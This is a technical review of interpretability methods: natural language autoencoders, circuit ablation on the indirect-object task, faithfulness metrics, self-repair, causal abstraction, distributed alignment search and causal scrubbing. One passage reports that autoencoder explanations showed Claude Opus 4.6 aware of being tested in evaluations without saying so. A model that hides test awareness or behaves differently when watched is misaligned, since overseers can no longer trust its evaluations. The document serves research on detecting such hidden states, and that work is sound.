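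Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the verbaliser had information about the made-up people and the target model did not. A faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report, but the trained one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those guesses would come from the verbaliser's own information.

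### Reconstruction as a test of truth

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds a check to the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with a second model, the reconstructor, which sees only the verbaliser's text and tries to rebuild the activation. They report

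fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Cosine similarity, another common measure, can make a reconstruction look better than it is. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales it so that chance counts as 0. If chance gives a similarity of 0.8, for example, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.5. The paper also checks explanations claim by claim, because a text with false claims can still produce a good overall reconstruction.

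Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from its explanation shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. The explanation can still be wrong about what the activation means. Anthropic's own results support this argument. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation said that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentioned. Deleting false claims that fit the topic, like this one, hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. The wrong title presumably helped reconstruction because it still indicated that the subject was Korean history.

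False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes over details and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this advice only for claims about the input text, not for claims about what the model was thinking.

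The researchers did rule out one way the verbaliser could inflate its reconstruction score, which is by encoding information in its exact wording. The score fell only slightly when they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French.

### Beyond the input text

Anthropic's accuracy tests don't settle whether NLAs reveal more than the input, because a language model given the full text would probably score well on all of them, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned this awareness in writing. However, a verbaliser that had recovered the text could also detect that a question looked like a benchmark.

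*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations with the original text as sources of information. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify attributes such as an essay writer's native language, from nine possibilities, using 32 wordings of the request. They gave it either the document or NLA explanations of four to eight activations from the document. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. All of the information originally came from the text, since the activations were computed from it, but the explanations revealed some that Qwen3-8B didn't report when it read the text. A stronger reader might have reported it.

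Keeping the text fixed and changing the model gives a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. Three copies processed the same message, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model read their activations. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy. These differences can't have come from the text or the verbaliser's own knowledge, because both stayed the same.

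To find out whether the model uses what an explanation mentions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

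That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, even though the edit did not change any numbers.

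## Testing circuits by removing or swapping parts of the model

A proposed circuit is a claim that certain components of a model produce a behaviour and the others hardly matter. Researchers can test the claim by disabling the other components and checking whether the behaviour survives. The best-studied case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, uses to choose between two names.

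### The indirect object circuit

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. The difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

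They also made corrupted prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same templates, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice, so there is no single right answer.

The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Its main groups work in three steps:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before.
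- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some of the other heads help to detect the repetition. Two "negative name movers" push against the right answer.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the model on normal prompts but replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over corrupted prompts from the same template. They left the MLPs in place. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10.

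faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

They preferred averages to zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an activation's usual level. An average over corrupted prompts keeps what those prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and removes what varies, such as the names.

### Six choices behind one score

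*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher makes in a test like this.

| Choice | Options | In the IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt | Average over corrupted prompts |
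| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit doesn't specify | Those the circuit doesn't specify |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Nodes are components such as attention heads, and edges are the connections between them. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. A branch is a complete path from input to output. Tests on branches, such as causal scrubbing, are more rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

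The expected result depends on which components researchers change and whether they start from a normal or a corrupted prompt. In a normal run, ablating the circuit should remove the behaviour, while ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, inserting the circuit's activations from the normal prompt should restore the behaviour. But information from the normal prompt can then spread through components outside the circuit, so researchers may attribute effects to the circuit that other components produced.

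Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. They then reran the IOI test, varying three of these choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Patching in activations from individual corrupted prompts gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when ablating nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, also lowered the scores. Scores rose with the number of corrupted prompts in the average, and they were higher when the subject's name came first ("When John and Mary...") than when it came second.

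The edge-level test with specific token positions had a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. This is awkward because the test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. Presumably the ablation removed something that normally weakens the preference for "Mary".

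The replacement value also strongly affected the results for a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0% of the time. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the patch added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. The circuit itself also scored 0% under this test.

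### Averaging over prompts

A good average score can hide poor results on individual prompts. The table shows logit differences for two made-up prompts.

| | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%, a perfect score, even though the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on either prompt. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 137.5%.

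Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% with the first method. Miller and colleagues used the second and got substantially higher figures for the same circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a closely related score and concluded that such outliers are mostly harmless. The outliers tend to occur where the full model shows little of the behaviour, so the score divides by a number close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the score is 10,100%, yet the circuit is off by only 1, as it is on both prompts in the table. This is a good reason to report the error in logits alongside the percentage. Division by a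 near-zero number doesn't as easily explain the spread in the middle half of the scores, and an average of 100% is still misleading if it comes from errors that cancel out.

### Sufficiency, necessity and back-up heads

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, reports both tests. The necessity test was less informative. Circuits from different discovery methods differed in how well they reproduced the model's answers, but removing any of them left a model that scored close to random.

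Part of a model can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary if the model has redundant parts. The clinic's model might have two separate groups of heads that detect the signature "Sent from my phone", either of which is enough to make it label a message urgent. Ablating one group would then change nothing, so a researcher might conclude that it plays no role. A circuit containing only one group would get a perfect faithfulness score even though it left out half of the mechanism.

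Wang and colleagues found something similar when they ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying "Mary" to the output. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) later described the same pattern in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect.

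Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike:

incompleteness = |logit difference of the circuit without K − logit difference of the model without K|

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole group such as the name movers, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, when they searched for the worst possible K. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets and whole groups showed that it was less complete.

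Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and they measure it by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already active as counterweights before the ablation, whereas the word "repair" suggests that they switch on afterward. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, a counterweight responds to it by subtracting 1, and other heads add 2, for a total of 4. Removing the name mover leaves the counterweight with nothing to oppose, so the total falls to 2. This drop of 2 is smaller than the name mover's contribution of 3, even though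 no other part has taken over its role.

To tell the two accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal in steps instead of deleting it. They write a later component's contribution as

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is reversed), "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A component that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 components they could test had a clear slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at others fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of the method followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

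That leaves three heads unexplained, and most of the evidence comes from one simple task. If the account is right, researchers could find counterweights in the undamaged model instead of discovering them by accident, and it would help explain why ablation methods give different results. Zero, average and patched values each move λ by a different amount, which the data determine rather than the researcher.

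### Statistical tests for circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better at the task.
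- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to it.

They applied these to six published circuits. Two came from tiny models compiled from hand-written programs, so their mechanisms were known in advance. The other four perform IOI, continue a repeated sequence (induction), name the next argument in a piece of Python documentation (docstring), and complete a date range with a later year (greater-than).

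| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, because the paper's main results list a pass but its appendix reports a failure, with fewer than half of the edges making a significant difference. The IOI circuit failed the equivalence test because it did better than the full model on only 24% of prompts, and the test required between 40% and 60%. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or around half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

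Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. In both tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit may pass because there was too little data to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Their two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's size, so their scores were not due to luck. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from outside the circuit under test, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from anywhere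 in the model.

In the necessity test, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros. Perhaps the remaining components, such as the negative name movers, pushed the answer in the wrong direction. Greater damage therefore doesn't always mean that a circuit contains more of the mechanism.

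### Whether circuits hold on new prompts

Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure generality, partly because it requires constructing suitable new examples. Wang and colleagues did test one change to the IOI prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, also repeating the other name should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 small rated "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The circuit led them to a real weakness, although they acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit.

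Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. Adding "Mary was happy" in the middle of the prompt makes both names appear twice, and adding another sentence about Mary makes her name appear three times. The three-step algorithm should fail on both versions.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
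|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation test. The circuit contains a path to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but not from the other names, because no other name is repeated in the original prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore hides the repetition of "Mary" from these heads. They detect only that "John" is repeated, so they always steer the model towards "Mary". In the full model, the heads receive both signals, so the prediction is less certain.

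When the researchers looked for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same heads as in the original circuit each time, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. This suggests that the model reuses many of the same components and connections, even though the published circuit doesn't predict its behaviour on these prompts.

Results are less encouraging when the prompts change more. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created variants of four tasks, for example by putting three people in an IOI prompt instead of two or by making the sentence passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. For IOI alone, the counts were 3 in both directions,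 14 in one and 4 in neither. Transfer in one direction may mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the seven complete failures are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

Testing on mixed data might not reveal such differences. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits they had found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit contained parts of both, so a high score on a varied set of prompts doesn't imply a single mechanism.

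Wu and colleagues also found that different templates for the same task activate different circuits, including on IOI. This differs from the variation between repeated runs of a discovery method. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to singular or plural subjects, the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no edges. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

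*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. GPT-2's circuits fell into groups that depended on the order of the names, which fits the different scores Miller and colleagues found for the two orders. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the groups depended on finer details of wording. Heads in different groups received different signals, so a model could reuse the same heads on new prompts, as Nainani and colleagues found, while passing different information between them.

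### The ablation as part of the task

The circuit that outperformed the full model is an extreme case of context distortion, a term from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the heads inside it, and some circuits still work well with the changed inputs while others do not. A circuit may therefore get a higher faithfulness score because the ablation disrupts it less.

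Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They took circuits that four automated discovery methods found for IOI and three other tasks, and compared pairs of the same size on two measures. The first was a standard faithfulness score, based on how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. The second was, for most tasks, how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 unseen prompts. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on unseen prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

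The loss from these mistakes was usually small, averaging about 1 to 2 percentage points. The second measure also came from patched runs, so it has some distortion too. For more direct evidence that the altered inputs matter, the researchers selected 100 of the wrong preferences and restored some of the original signals from outside the two circuits. This reversed the preference in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some reversals could have happened by chance, but they counted a reversal only if it also held on prompts not used in the search.

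Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform, which explains why some ablations disagree. In one of the tiny compiled models, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every prompt of a given length, so patching from another prompt of that length leaves them intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys them, so the connection becomes essential. Both results are valid, because the circuit has to supply the positions itself only under zero ablation.

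The right ablation for IOI also depends on what researchers want to explain. They should use zero ablation to study how GPT-2 works out that a name should come next, because averages from similar prompts already contain that information. If they want to explain how the model then picks the right name, they should use averages. The choice of prompts to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues used corrupted prompts because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, and a circuit that couldn't detect the repetition might have passed the test.

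Some choices are still better than others. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the same level of detail as the claim made about it, so that claims about edges are tested on edges and claims about particular positions are tested at those positions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs several kinds of ablation and reports each result separately, along with how stable the circuit is and how well it transfers to related tasks. Reporting the results separately makes sense if different ablations require the circuit to do different tasks. For example, a circuit that passes when the ablation uses averages but fails when it uses zeros may explain well how the model chooses "Mary" over "John" but explain poorly how it comes to write a name at all.

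## Testing a proposed algorithm against the model's internals

A circuit identifies the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour, but not what they compute. For example, researchers could have found the right 26 heads for the IOI circuit but be wrong that these heads detect the repeated name and copy the other one. To test such an account, researchers write it as an algorithm and match each of its variables to activations in the model. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

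Researchers call this relation causal abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it with a mapping τ that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For every input x and every intervention i on the network,

τ(network's state on x, after i) = algorithm's state on τ(x), after τ(i)

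For a proposed algorithm to count as a causal abstraction of a network, intervening in the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm. Ordinary accuracy tests cover only the case without an intervention. The definition is broad enough that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms.

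### An interchange intervention on three numbers

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the sum right. (A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a similar network.) The network might first compute a + b, store the result in a hidden unit U, and then add c. Or it might store b + c in U and then add a. Both algorithms give the right sum for every input, so testing the network's answers can't distinguish between them.

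An interchange intervention can. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and saves the activation at U. The researcher then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrites U with the saved activation. The two hypotheses predict different outputs:

- If U holds a + b, the source supplies 4 + 5 = 9 and the base supplies c = 3, so the output should be 12.
- If U holds b + c, the source supplies 5 + 7 = 12 and the base supplies a = 1, so the output should be 13.

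An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use U, and an output of 16 that U already holds the complete sum. One pair of inputs is not enough to show that U holds b + c, because an output of 13 also fits a network that computes a + c first (11 + 2 = 13). Changing the source to (4, 6, 7) separates these two hypotheses, since the output should then be 14 if U holds b + c and 13 if it holds a + c.

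The researcher doesn't need to know how U encodes the number 9, because the source input sets the variable in the network and in the algorithm at the same time. This saves writing out τ for the intermediate variables, and only the outputs need comparing. The usual score is

interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all pairs tested

A network can solve a task perfectly and still have a low IIA, which means it doesn't use the proposed algorithm, or at least not in the proposed place. Even a perfect IIA doesn't rule out other algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrates that several can fit the same network.

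### Learning where the variables are

In the addition example, a single unit held the variable. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem in the 2023 paper with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

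and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is always right. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. The base input has p false and q true, and in the source both are true. Swapping in the source's p should change the answer to "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

The network stores p and q separately, but along directions rotated 20 degrees from its neurons. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives two numbers that equal p and q exactly. If the researcher swaps the first number and then undoes the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

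Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from data:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
2. A rotation matrix R converts the base and source activations to new coordinates. The first k coordinates of the base take the source's values, and the inverse of R converts the result back.
3. The network finishes its run, and gradient descent adjusts R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's own weights don't change.
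4. After training, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs.

With k = 1, this amounts to finding a direction v of length 1 and patching along it:

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Coordinates that match no variable go into a leftover subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity with no function in the task. Boundless DAS, a later version of DAS, also learns how many dimensions to assign to the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it on the language model Alpaca.

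Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. They found variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. They also got 100% with a language model that classified whether one sentence implies another, for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But this variable split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had apparently stored both words without yet computing the relation between them. The first network's variables did not split in this way, so a perfect IIA meant something different in each case.

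### Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, the researcher keeps every variable in the hypothesis at its original value and scrambles everything else. If the hypothesis is right, the scrambling should not worsen the model's performance.

Suppose the addition network has three hidden units, and the hypothesis is that U holds a + b, V holds c and W does nothing. The test goes as follows:

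1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Arrows run from a and b to U, from c to V, and from U and V to the output.
2. Pick a test input, such as (1, 2, 3).
3. Replace the activation at U with the one from a random input that has the same a + b, such as (0, 3, 8). Replace V's with the one from a random input that has the same c, such as (6, 1, 3). Replace W's with one from any input at all.
4. In a deeper network, do the same for the components that feed each of these units, working back towards the input.
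5. Repeat with many test inputs and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

Under this hypothesis the output should still be 6. If U really holds b + c and V holds a, the scrubbed network adds 11 and 6 and outputs 17.

For a language model, researchers usually measure performance by the loss, and report

share preserved = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

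where the random loss is what the model would get if its outputs had nothing to do with its inputs. If the original loss is 1, the random loss 5 and the scrubbed loss 2, the hypothesis preserves 75% of the performance.

In step 4, researchers treat each path separately as they work back through the network. If one head feeds two later components, each can receive that head's output from a different random input. This lets researchers test claims such as "this head matters only to that one", but the test takes a lot of computation, and they must first write a hypothesis in that much detail.

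### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Causal scrubbing can accept a wrong hypothesis that an interchange intervention would reject. Suppose someone wrongly proposes that U, V and W each store all three numbers, and that the output step takes a from U, b from V and c from W. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can only replace an activation with one from an input that has the same three numbers. That is the same input, so the network's performance doesn't change. In an interchange intervention, copying U from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the hypothesis is right, but the network gives 12.

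Both tests compare only final outputs, so a hypothesis can pass them even if it includes invented steps that never affect the output. A third method, locally consistent abstractions, detects such steps by learning a mapping for every variable and checking that each one follows from the variables immediately before it. But an incomplete hypothesis can still pass this check. For example, if a network computes its answer with two identical mechanisms and averages the results, a hypothesis that mentions only one of them describes each of its steps correctly and will often pass. An interchange intervention on that mechanism would move the output only halfway to the predicted value.

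| False or incomplete hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit stores the whole input | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Includes extra steps that never affect the output | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Mentions only one of two identical mechanisms | Reject | Reject | Often accept |

Causal scrubbing compares average performance, so a higher loss on some inputs can offset a lower loss on others, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) judges each pair of inputs separately. But causal scrubbing can combine activations from more inputs at once than ordinary patching can, and a wrong hypothesis may fail only on those combinations. None of the methods is the strictest in every case, so an important hypothesis is worth testing in more than one way.

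### The dispute over dormant pathways

DAS searches for any direction that makes the intervention work, so it can find one the model doesn't use. The earlier three-number patching example is a small case of this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain such a direction as the sum of two others. Activations differ between inputs along the first, called the disconnected direction, but these differences don't affect the output. The second is called the dormant direction because activations hardly vary along it, though the output would change if they did. Since activations differ along the disconnected direction, patching along the sum also moves them along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

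Neuron activity in an MLP layer can change in many ways without changing the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on that vector.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an actual case in the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction that records which of the two names came first, once in the MLP neurons of layer 8, a layer whose MLP had seemed unimportant to the circuit, and once in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. Their main measure was

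fractional logit difference decrease = 1 − (logit difference after patching / original logit difference)

A value of 0% means no effect, and a value above 100% means the model now scores the other name higher on average, as intended. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the answer changed.

| What they patched | Logit difference decrease | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
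| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real representation of name order.

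In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and got similar figures, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. To them, 4% means that DAS found nothing in the MLP, so there was no success to explain. They add that the logit measure can show a large effect when behaviour hasn't changed. For example, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a decrease of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each have half the required effect could together change the answer.

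They also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. A direction could pass that test merely by making the model repeat the source's answer. This objection seems right, and it applies to anyone who uses DAS without testing on new examples.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the check for illusions wrongly rejects good directions. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that turns an input x into the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when they remove the disconnected part of this direction and patch with what remains, the output is only 1.8, so the check would classify the direction as an illusion.

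That figure depends on the choice of scale. Wu and colleagues use what remains of the direction without rescaling it, although its length is below 1. They suggest that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen their case, but the patch then gives an output of 5, so the direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction in this network, the sum of the first two numbers, then also gives 5 and passes. The check therefore fails to separate the good direction from the bad one at either scale. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in the toy network artificial, because rotating its hidden numbers would make the illusory direction the natural one. They base their case on GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

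The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find the order of the names in GPT-2's residual stream, and neither believes the model keeps it in that MLP layer. Someone using DAS can guard against the problem by also patching the whole component and reporting how often the answer changes.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

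- The possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can in practice produce every token in their vocabulary.

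The proof works because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Activations that differ for every input contain enough information to recover the input. In the addition example, a flexible enough mapping could recover the base (1, 2, 3) and the source's b + c = 12 from the hidden units, calculate 13, and set the hidden units to values that make the network output 13. Such a mapping could also make the network output 12, as the other hypothesis predicts. Both algorithms would then have an IIA of 100%, whatever the network normally does.

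A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear mappings, starting with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear mappings the drop disappeared, so IIA no longer gave evidence of where the variables were. The most complex mapping reached an IIA of more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which stored the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. The researchers attributed this to the mappings still being too small.

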